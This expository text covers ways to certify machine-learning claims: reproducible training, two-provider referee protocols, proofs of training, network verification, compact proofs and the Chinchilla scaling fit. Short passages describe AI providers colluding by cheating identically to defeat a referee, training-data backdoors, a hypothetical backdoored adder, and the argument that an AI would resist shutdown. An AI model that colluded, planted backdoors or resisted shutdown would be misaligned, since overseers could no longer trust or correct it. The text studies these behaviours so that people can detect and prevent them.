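A verifier could set the tolerance to zero if an honest rerun always gave exactly the same weights. Honest reruns can differ, mainly because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In 16-bit floating point, for example, (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048 because each 1 is lost to rounding, while 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models divide them differently.

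In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the trainer calculate with extra precision, round after each intermediate step, and share the rounding decisions with the auditor. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models with up to 117 million parameters.

Gensyn, a company that develops verification for machine learning, fixes the order of the operations instead. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that the company trained this way on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn published the data, the code, a digital fingerprint of the model's state after each step, and the weights after every hundredth step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, including one with an Apple chip, and should get the same bits as the original cluster.

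Gensyn reports that training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software. The company also used 8-bit integers to save time, and the model predicted text somewhat less well than a version trained in the usual 16-bit format. Gensyn describes the library that performs the operations as proprietary, so auditors have to include it in their trusted base unless someone writes another that rounds the same way.

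Checking the entire run takes many people, because a single GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years to repeat what the cluster of 48 did in almost 28 days. At about 4.7 million tokens per step, the run has roughly 85,000 steps. If 1,000 auditors each replay one step at random, the chance that anyone checks a particular step is about 1.2%. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough for a backdoor, so auditors should divide all the steps among themselves.

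Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, found a way to avoid most of the slowdown in a format that stores numbers in about four bits. They check whether a sum needed any rounding at all. The terms of a sum in this format are whole-number multiples of a common unit, λ:

s = λ(m₁ + m₂ + … + m_K)

If |m₁| + |m₂| + … + |m_K| is less than 2^24, then every partial sum is also less than 2^24 in absolute value, whatever order the machine adds the terms in. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent all whole numbers of this size exactly, and the same holds after multiplying by λ, provided λ is neither extremely large nor extremely small. The machine therefore never rounds, and the order of addition doesn't change the result. CertiSum checks the condition using a quick upper bound on the total, so it doesn't have to add up the terms a second time. When this check fails, or when it would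 rarely succeed, CertiSum calculates the sum exactly by a slower method.

In tests of CertiSum, a model with 8 billion parameters went through exactly the same states on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. CertiSum added between 12% and 77% to the time per step, depending on the model and the size of the input. These figures are much better than Gensyn's, but the test covered only 200 steps, and the added time is measured against ordinary training in the same 4-bit format. A full training run on two vendors' machines would be stronger evidence.

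Reproducible training is also useful to large developers themselves, because it makes faults easier to find. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, has a fully deterministic training system. DeepSeek can therefore repeat its own runs, but an auditor with different hardware needs reproducibility across hardware, a stronger property that CertiSum and OPEN-1B aim for.

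### A referee for two trainers

With exact reproducibility, a person with a small computer can settle a dispute about a large training run. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), also from Gensyn, a client gives the same training job to two or more providers. If they return the same weights, the client accepts them. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong:

1. Each provider sends fingerprints of the model's state at, say, 20 points during training. The referee looks for the first point where they differ.
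2. The providers rerun only the part of the training just before that point and send 20 more fingerprints from it. They repeat this until they have found the first step on which they disagree. For a run of 8,000 steps, this takes three rounds, because 20³ = 8,000.
3. Within that step, the referee finds the first operation, such as a matrix multiplication, for which the providers had the same inputs and reported different outputs.
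4. The referee carries out this one operation and rejects any provider who got it wrong.

The providers repeat less than 6% of the training, and the referee does a tiny fraction of one step. If at least one provider is honest, the client gets the right weights.

Arun and colleagues report that their reproducible operations slowed down a model with about a billion parameters by around 60%, so a client using two providers pays for about 3.2 times the original computation. The slowdown for OPEN-1B was much larger even though both use the same company's library, probably because OPEN-1B's developers compared it with highly optimized software on a whole cluster.

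The guarantee fails if all the providers are dishonest in the same way. This is a serious concern when AI systems do the work, because two copies of the same system may cheat in the same way without communicating. A client should choose providers with different owners and different AI systems, just as people who run several kernels should choose kernels that share no code.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

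A zero-knowledge proof of training needs no second provider and no honest party. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), the trainer commits to a dataset and proves after each step that the new weights follow from the old ones and the data. The system, Kaizen, merges each new proof with the previous one. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training lasted.

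A cryptographic proof of training meets the de Bruijn criterion almost exactly, but it takes far too long to produce. Kaizen needs 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, with 16 images per step, so 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. Arun and colleagues estimate that cryptographic proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they verify. At that rate, proving the 14-day training run in the earlier example would take at least 380 years on a single chip.

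| Work | What others can check | Model size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step, with secret data and weights | 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per step |
| Liang and colleagues | The score, with secret weights | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds per 512 tokens (estimated) |
| Arun and colleagues | The work of two or more providers | About 1 billion | About 60% more time for each provider |
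| Donaghy and colleagues | Any step of one published run | 1.61 billion | 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual time |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Training in a 4-bit format on two vendors' GPUs | 8 to 14 billion | 12% to 77% more time |

For models with more than a billion parameters, it is practical today to replay the training but not to prove it cryptographically. Replay requires the trainer to show someone the data and weights, which companies may refuse to do.

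Someone can misuse any of these methods by running the training honestly many times and reporting only the run they like. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) warns that trainers can bias a model through their choice of random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run. A proof that they followed the algorithm doesn't reveal this. Researchers could prevent it by publishing a commitment to the method and data, then taking the seed from a public lottery. They would also have to commit to the number of runs and report every one.

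### Interactive proofs for learning

A client who only wants a good model may not care how anyone trained it. In 2021, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues defined a kind of interactive proof for this situation. A verifier and an untrusted prover can both obtain labelled examples from the same source, but the verifier has fewer of them, or a cheaper kind. There is also a fixed class H of possible prediction rules. The prover proposes a rule h and answers the verifier's questions, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

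- If the prover is honest, the verifier very probably accepts a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in H.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier very probably does not accept a rule that is worse than this.

Measuring the error rate of h is easy, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound no matter how complicated h is. Showing that no other rule in H does much better is harder. If the verifier already knows that some rule in H makes no errors, it only has to measure the error rate of h. As with the random sample of approved formal statements, 300 examples without an error are then enough to put that rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, even if finding h took millions of examples.

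Otherwise the prover has to supply evidence that every rule in H makes errors. Suppose each rule in H predicts "no" for numbers below some threshold and "yes" for the rest. The prover claims that every threshold has an error rate of at least 10%, and names two intervals, A and B, with A entirely to the left of B. According to the prover, 10% of all examples lie in A and are labeled "yes", and another 10% lie in B and are labeled "no".

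- A threshold to the right of A gets the "yes" examples in A wrong.
- Any other threshold is to the left of B and gets the "no" examples in B wrong.

Every threshold therefore has an error rate of at least 10%. The verifier only has to estimate two percentages from random examples instead of searching through all possible thresholds.

With a single threshold this saves little, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the saving grows for problems that combine many thresholds. Learning d thresholds takes a number of examples proportional to d, while verifying them takes a number roughly proportional to √d. For 10,000 thresholds, that means 10,000 examples to learn and 100 to verify, ignoring constant factors. In another of their protocols, the prover has to choose which examples get labeled, while the verifier can use random labeled examples. They also found a class of rules for which verifying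 takes almost as many examples as learning.

Nobody has a similar protocol for large language models. The class of billion-parameter models has no known structure that would let a prover show, with a few intervals or something comparable, that every model in it makes errors. A developer can prove that a model does well on random questions, but not that it is close to the best model of its size.

### Claims with no short certificate

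"No better method exists" is a claim about every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. One better method would refute it, and a rerun could confirm the refutation. But 1,000 failed attempts don't prove it, even if each failure has a certificate.

A claim that no alternative is much better can have a short certificate when the alternatives form a well-understood set. Tan and colleagues prove that a model is close to the best possible one for convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys. For example, suppose the loss depends on one parameter w, and its slope increases by at least 2 for each unit increase in w. If the slope at the current w is 0.02, the lowest point is at most 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 away, so the slope at this one point rules out every alternative farther away. The loss of a large neural network has many valleys, and the slope in one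 doesn't limit how deep the others can be. Even a proof that some weights are the best for a given network would not rule out a better network.

Causal explanations are also hard to certify. Suppose researchers add a layer to a model, its score rises by two points, and they say the score rose because the layer helps the model remember earlier parts of a text. Anyone can retrain the model without the layer and confirm that the score falls. But the layer adds parameters, and any extra parameters might have helped as much. Another run could test this by putting the same number of parameters elsewhere in the model. If that model scores lower than the one with the layer, the layer may still have helped by making training more stable, or it may work only with that dataset. Testing each possibility requires new runs, and a checker has no complete list of the possibilities.

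The computation needed also grows quickly when several changes interact. A method that combines ten changes has 2^10 = 1,024 versions, one for each subset of the changes. Training each version once at the size used above takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, as many as the search through 1,000 methods. The results would show which combinations score well, but researchers would still have to work out why.

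## Proofs about learning algorithms and trained networks

Some claims about machine learning are mathematical, so a kernel can check proofs of them without anyone running an experiment. Learning theory has theorems about whole classes of models. A trained network is a fixed function given by a list of numbers, so people can also prove properties of a particular network.

### Generalization bounds

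Training picks a model because its loss on the training data is low, so the model usually does worse on new data. A generalization bound limits this gap for every model that training could have picked. Suppose the data are n independent draws x₁ to xₙ, and each possible model has a function f that gives its loss on an example. The largest gap is

D = sup |(1/n) Σ f(xₖ) − E[f(x)]|

where "sup" stands for the largest value over all the functions f (strictly, the least upper bound). D tends to be larger when the models are more flexible. Rademacher complexity measures flexibility by how well the models can fit noise. Each example gets a random sign σₖ, either 1 or −1, and

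R = E[sup |(1/n) Σ σₖ f(xₖ)|]

If no loss exceeds b in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D ≤ 2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

For example, suppose a model predicts a label y, which is 1 or −1, by multiplying each input in a list x by its weight in a list w and adding the products. Its loss is −y(w·x). If x and w, as vectors, each have length at most 1, then R is at most 1/√n, however many weights there are. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most about 0.02 + 0.025 = 0.045 for all such models at once.

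The same theorem is useless for a network that can memorize any labels. Such a network can produce any pattern of zeros and ones as its losses, including a loss of 1 exactly where the more common sign occurs. R is then at least 1/2, and the theorem only guarantees that two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by no more than about 1, which is called a vacuous bound.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved the theorem in Lean. Their proof follows the textbooks:

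1. Comparing the data with a second independent sample, and randomly swapping examples between the two, shows that D is at most 2R on average.
2. Replacing one example changes D by at most 2b/n.
3. By McDiarmid's inequality, a quantity that no single example can change much rarely strays far from its average.

The hard part was a condition that textbooks tend to leave implicit. Networks with real-valued weights form an uncountable family, and the sup over such a family may not have a well-defined probability distribution, so Sonoda and colleagues had to state when a countable subset of the models gives the same sup. Bagnall and Stewart's 2019 formalization had avoided the problem by allowing only finitely many parameter values. The bounded-loss condition also matters more in Lean than on paper. Lean defines the sup of an unbounded set of real numbers as 0, so without that condition a terrible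 class of models could have a formal gap of zero.

The later library *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) goes further by formalizing results about random processes and applying them to regression. People designed the proofs and AI agents worked out the steps in Lean, and this work again exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) adds five cases from statistics and explains what a successful build does and does not certify. None of these proofs can confirm that a real dataset consists of independent draws, which the theorem by Sonoda and colleagues assumes.

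### How tight the bounds are for language models

For large networks, researchers get better bounds by compressing the model. If a scheme fixed in advance can describe the trained model in C bits, the model is one of at most 2^C possibilities. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them at once, gives for a loss between 0 and 1

gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, compressed to two bits each, and was trained on two trillion tokens in two billion documents. The bound is 4.9, which is vacuous, if n counts documents, but 0.16 if n counts tokens.

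*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. The bounds required compressing the models so heavily that they wrote poor text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) showed how to count individual tokens as data points, even though the tokens in a document are not independent. This allowed milder compression and gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, a model people used in practice.

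The token-counting argument compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text, so the bound applies to new continuations of the training texts, not to new texts. Also, a bound counts as "non-vacuous" if it is merely better than random guessing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, random guessing has a loss of about 15 bits per token, so a bound of 14 would qualify. A score on fresh test questions is therefore better evidence about a finished model. The bounds are more useful for explaining why large models generalize at all. For instance, the 2023 work found that larger models compress better and have better bounds.

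### Interval propagation and branch-and-bound

Verifiers of trained networks start from a set of inputs and try to prove that every output satisfies some condition. The simplest method is interval propagation. Take the small network

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with x₁ in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7], and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
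2. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU changes neither.
3. f is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

This proves that f lies in [0.6, 1.4], but the true range is smaller. ReLU changes nothing here, so f equals (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. Interval propagation gives a wider range because it bounds each term separately, without requiring x₁ to have the same value in both. To reach 1.4, x₁ would have to be 1.1 in the first term and 0.9 in the second.

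The computed range [0.6, 1.4] proves the condition f ≥ 0.5, but it can't prove f ≥ 0.7, even though that condition also holds. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem and computes the range again on each part. Cutting the range of x₁ in half gives [0.7, 1.3] for both halves, which is enough to prove f ≥ 0.7. Cutting it into ten equal pieces gives [0.78, 1.22]. Cutting the range of x₂ in half instead leaves the overall range at [0.6, 1.4], so a verifier has to choose its cuts well.

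A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would create 2^3072 pieces. Verifiers therefore often split on neurons instead, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains. Splitting on a ReLU gives one case where its input is negative and its output is 0, and another where the input passes through unchanged. The verifier tightens its bounds after each split and drops every case that can no longer violate the condition, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially. The best tools also carry linear expressions through the network instead of plain intervals. In the example, x₁ then cancels, which gives the exact range without any split.

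### The 2026 competition

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, proving the condition in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

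| Network | Parameters | Questions settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some questions about VGGNet-16 let only one pixel change. The questions about the transformers let every input change by up to 1/255, and the benchmark's organizers had removed the easy ones. Transformers are the architecture behind language models, but these two have only two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier.

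Another tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer questions and got full marks. Under the rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The benchmark's designers had left out images for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on two other benchmarks. Its 200 transformer answers may all be correct, but nobody can confirm that from the answers alone.

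Eight of the 13 tools received at least one such penalty. α,β-CROWN received one, on a benchmark designed to have hard-to-find counterexamples. Agate received 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8, came second and received no penalties. This is a good record for a program written largely by AI, but passing tests doesn't prove that the program is correct.

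### Verifiers that emit proofs

A counterexample needs no separate proof, because anyone can check it by running it through the network. A verifier that reports that none exists needs to supply a proof, as a SAT solver does when it reports that a formula is unsatisfiable. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that records its case splits as a tree, with evidence at the end of each branch that the branch contains no counterexample. The checker goes through the tree and checks this evidence by adding up multiples of known inequalities.

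*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states exactly what a checker has to test for one kind of evidence. Suppose the known inequalities are Ax ≤ b and the claim is gᵀx ≤ β. The certificate is a list of multipliers λ, and the checker accepts if

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β

In the example, adding x₁ ≥ 0.9 to −x₂ ≥ −0.6 gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.3, so the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged. Adding x₁ ≥ 0.9 to x₂ ≥ 0.4 gives x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.3, so the first ReLU does too. Then f = 2x₂, and multiplying x₂ ≥ 0.4 by 2 gives f ≥ 0.8. The multipliers are 1 for each inequality in the two sums and 2 in the last step.

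One reason to want such proofs is that verifiers calculate with floating-point numbers, and a small rounding error can make them miss a counterexample. But the checker built into Marabou, a well-known verifier, also uses floating-point numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement that calculates exactly. Its developers wrote it in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover, so that they could also prove the checker sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) continues this work. *TorchLean*, which ties a network's Lean definition to the program people run, takes a similar approach. It has a sound version of interval propagation in Lean, and for tighter bounds it uses Lean to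 check certificates from outside solvers.

The evidence on each branch of the proof tree can be short. According to *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025), a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 multipliers. But the tree may have a huge number of branches. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions in proof size of 37% to 82%, but this doesn't change how the tree grows. A method that always gave short proofs would show that NP = coNP, which is still an open question in complexity theory and which most experts believe is false.

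A proof about a network in exact arithmetic also may not hold for the program that runs it, because the program rounds. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software. Its benchmark of 912 problems accounts for rounding, but only includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters. The verification competition had to change its rules because of rounding. A counterexample that violates the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer refutes another tool's proof.

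Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs when a tool finds no counterexample is a longer-term goal. The ACT result is a good reason to require them soon. Requiring them would also make an AI-written verifier such as Vibecheck as trustworthy as any other.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its inputs, whereas a competition proof usually covers the neighbourhood of one input. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

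Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain procedure never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this shape, and the second is a run of that procedure on one model's weights. The run is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the run.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
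| Use the model's structure and consider at most three distinct numbers at a time | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation of how the model works | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third takes 16 times fewer operations than the second and loses 25 points.

The savings came from mechanistic interpretability, which translates a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. These models attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. When a number increases by 1, the attention it gets is multiplied by about 3.4, so 12 gets almost 12 times as much attention as 10. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Knowing this makes it possible to handle many inputs together instead of trying them one by one.

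Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to test explanations. If two explanations of a network conflict, the one that yields a shorter proof or a tighter bound has the stronger case.

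The loss of accuracy in the short proofs comes mostly from what the explanation leaves out. Removing the part of the attention that depends on order changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%, but a proof has to assume that this part has the worst possible effect. Such assumptions add up. If a network has 100 unexplained terms of size 0.01 with unpredictable signs, their sum is typically around 0.1, but a proof has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues consider this the key challenge for the method, and it should get worse in larger networks, which have more such terms.

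### Local properties, toy models and weaker guarantees

These proofs are still far from covering the systems that worry people. A proof that one photograph keeps its label when its pixels change slightly does not apply to any other photograph. In another part of the competition, the proofs cover every state of a control system within fixed limits, but those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Gross and colleagues cover all inputs, but for a task that one line of ordinary code can do. They also had a perfect specification of that task, and nobody has a good specification of honesty.

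One response is to accept weaker guarantees that scale better. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction, which works from random samples. Suppose someone runs a network on 999 random inputs and notes the lowest output. If the next input comes from the same source, the chance that its output is even lower is at most 1 in 1,000, because each of the 1,000 inputs is equally likely to give the lowest output. This bound holds for a network of any size. But the guarantee is close to what an ordinary test provides, and it offers no protection against someone who chooses the input.

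Gross and colleagues suggest another approach, replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. For the 100 unexplained terms, the estimate would be around 0.1 instead of 1. This could be more informative than sampling, because an estimate based on the weights might reveal failures too rare to turn up in any test. But the estimate assumes that the terms are unrelated. Training could produce terms that all have the same sign on certain inputs, and a developer could arrange this deliberately. A small program can't confirm the assumption, so until someone can say when such an estimate is safe to use, it is useful evidence but not a certificate.

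A convincing result at scale would be a certificate that bounds the rate of a rare failure in a real language model. Suppose a model with a billion parameters adds 20-digit numbers and is claimed to get at most one pair in 10^12 wrong. Supporting this claim with 95% confidence by sampling would require about 3 × 10^12 random pairs without an error. At 60 tokens per pair, that is 3.6 × 10^23 operations, or 3,000 times as many as training the billion-parameter model in the previous section. If a small checker accepted a proof of the claim using no more computation than the training took, it would establish a bound that testing could not establish with the same computation.

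Researchers could try the same method on a second model, with a backdoor that makes it add wrongly whenever the first number ends in ten particular digits. This happens in one pair out of 10^10, so a test with a million random pairs would almost certainly miss it. A sound method could not certify the second model. If the method did certify the first model, people could use it to rule out such backdoors without knowing what to look for.

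## How much of machine learning research admits certificates

A machine learning paper can contain a theorem, a program, a measured score and an explanation of the score, and each needs different evidence. The table gives the strongest certificate available today for each main kind of contribution. For claims about experiments, the checker is usually a program that repeats part of the work, and it is much larger than a kernel.

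| Contribution | Strongest certificate | Checker | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A formal proof | A kernel | Whether the formal statement matches the claim, and whether its assumptions hold in practice |
| Algorithm | A proof of its stated guarantee, or a witness with each output | A kernel, or a short program that tests the witness | Whether the guarantee covers what users need |
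| Faster implementation | A proof that it returns the same results as the old version, plus the code for timing it | A kernel or equivalence checker for the results, a rerun for the speed | Whether the timed tasks are typical |
| Performance comparison | Code, data and settings for new training runs of both methods | A rerun and a statistical test | Whether the researchers chose fair datasets and tuned both methods equally well |
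| Scaling law | The measured losses, the fitting code and the unrounded results | A program that repeats the fit | Whether the formula is the right one and holds for larger models |
| Benchmark | A proof about the scoring code, and fingerprints of the questions | A kernel, and a program that looks for duplicates | Whether the labels are right and the test measures the intended skill |
| Interpretability finding | A compact proof for a very small network, otherwise a repeatable experiment on the network | A program that computes the bound, or a rerun | Whether the explanation describes the network's behaviour elsewhere |
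| Conceptual argument about alignment | A proof that the conclusion follows from the premises | A kernel | Whether the premises are true |

A certificate often covers less than the claim in a paper's abstract. For a conceptual argument, the part that a kernel can check may be trivial. Suppose someone argues that an advanced AI would resist being switched off. The premises are that the AI always chooses the action that best serves its goal, and that it serves the goal better while running. The conclusion follows in a line or two, so a formal proof would add almost nothing. The main dispute is whether AI systems behave as the first premise describes.

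### What the published counts show

The share of theory papers is the closest thing to a count of research that a kernel could check. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Theory papers fell from 10% of the total in 2014 to 6% in 2024, but their number grew from about 120 to about 720 because the conferences published ten times as many papers.

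In an older count, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that 9% of submissions to NeurIPS 2019 named theory as their primary subject. This is close to the 10.3% of papers accepted that year that Coakley and colleagues classified as theoretical.

But 6% is not the share of research that a kernel could check, because theory papers also contain informal claims about what their theorems mean, and empirical papers can contain a lemma or an algorithm with a proof.

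For experiments, it matters how many papers give outsiders enough to repeat the work. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Another 27% used open data without sharing code. An earlier study had reproduced the findings of 86% of papers with both and 33% of papers with only the data. Coakley and colleagues combine these figures to estimate how many empirical papers from 2024 others could reproduce:

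0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64

The 86% estimate is rough. It is six papers out of seven, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 97%. The language model also checked only whether a paper mentions a link to its code, not whether the code works.

A checker could also rerun an experiment and confirm every reported score without establishing which method is better. For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at two leading conferences how they ran their experiments. According to Varoquaux's online summary, 35.6% of the NeurIPS authors and 48.6% of the ICLR authors replied. Studies typically reported four results per model and task, and only about half used a different random seed for each experiment. In the earlier example, even five runs of each method could easily miss a one-point advantage.

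In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed the NeurIPS 2017 papers on supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, and reached the harsher conclusion that complete arguments for an algorithm's effectiveness were rare.

Newer labels for papers reveal little about whether their results admit certificates. NeurIPS (2026) began asking authors in its main track to choose one of five contribution types: general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results. It expects most of them to choose "general". Even papers of the same type can differ, as its two examples of negative results show. One is a proof that certain fairness criteria conflict, which a kernel could check, while the other relies largely on experiments with neural networks.

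None of these classifications separates claims that could have a certificate from claims that could not, so any overall percentage would be a guess.

### Papers and claims

The answer also depends on whether one counts papers or claims. *The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) used a language model to extract contributions from 655,000 papers, starting with research on language processing and following citations into other fields. The average was 9.1 contributions per paper, including small ones such as a new metric or a follow-up analysis. Earlier researchers had counted an average of 3.2 main contributions in the introductions of computer science papers.

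Suppose every paper makes nine claims, and each has an independent 50% chance of being one that a certificate could support. Half of all claims are then certifiable, but 99.8% of papers contain at least one certifiable claim, and only 0.2% contain only certifiable claims. Someone could therefore describe the same research as almost entirely certifiable or almost entirely uncertifiable, depending on whether a paper needs one certifiable claim or nine to count.

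Even papers that mainly argue for an opinion usually contain something to check. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) examined 191 such papers and found that only 12.6% had no identifiable artifact (roughly, a concrete piece of empirical material). But checking the artifact may do little to show whether the argument is right. A paper might correctly report that certain models fail a test and then argue that governments should ban those models, which does not follow from the test alone.

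### The Chinchilla study, claim by claim

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a language model's size and its training data. They concluded that the number of parameters and the number of training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and reported that it outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about the same amount of computation.

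They estimated the best balance in three ways. The third was to fit a formula to the losses of several hundred training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, and minimizing the loss for a fixed C gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Small errors in the fitted values of α and β change how many parameters and tokens a team should use. If α and β are equal, a team with 100 times as much computation should use ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. If α is 0.34 and β is 0.28, it should use about eight times as many parameters and 12.5 times as many tokens.

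Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and repeated the third method. They found that the original fit disagreed with the other two methods and did not even match its own data well. They identified two causes:

- The optimizer, the program that searches for the best constants, had stopped too early.
- The study had rounded the constants too much. For example, if β is 0.285 and someone rounds it to 0.28, the term B/D^β becomes about 15% too large for a trillion tokens.

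The confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would require more than 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500. Confidence intervals usually shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so these were too narrow by a factor of about 35 or more.

A recomputable fit would have exposed all three problems. Hoffmann and colleagues would have had to publish the table of losses, the fitting code and the unrounded constants. A checker could then have searched for better constants, starting from the published ones. Finding a better set would prove that the published constants are not the best fit, while failing to find one would be weaker evidence that they are, because the search could have missed it.

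| Claim | Possible certificate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The training runs ended with these losses | Logs that others can replay | Whether the researchers chose good settings for every model size |
| These constants fit the losses best | The data, code and unrounded constants | Whether another formula would fit better |
| The constants are this precise | A repeat of the interval calculation | Errors that affect all the runs in the same way |
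| Parameters and data should grow in equal proportion | A proof that this follows from the formula when α = β | Whether α and β are equal, and whether the formula holds far beyond the data |
| Chinchilla outperforms Gopher | The weights of both models and the tests | Whether the better balance is the reason |

The choice of formula is still in dispute. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a rival on the same data. On one full set of training runs, both formulas account for more than 99% of the variation in loss. On a reduced version of that set, the Chinchilla formula has an error of 9.82 on the most distant predictions, compared with 1.57 for the rival. But with one modification to both methods, the Chinchilla formula makes better distant predictions from the full set, with an error of 0.79 against 1.55. A checker could confirm all of these fits, but researchers would still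 have to decide which formula to use for a model ten times larger.

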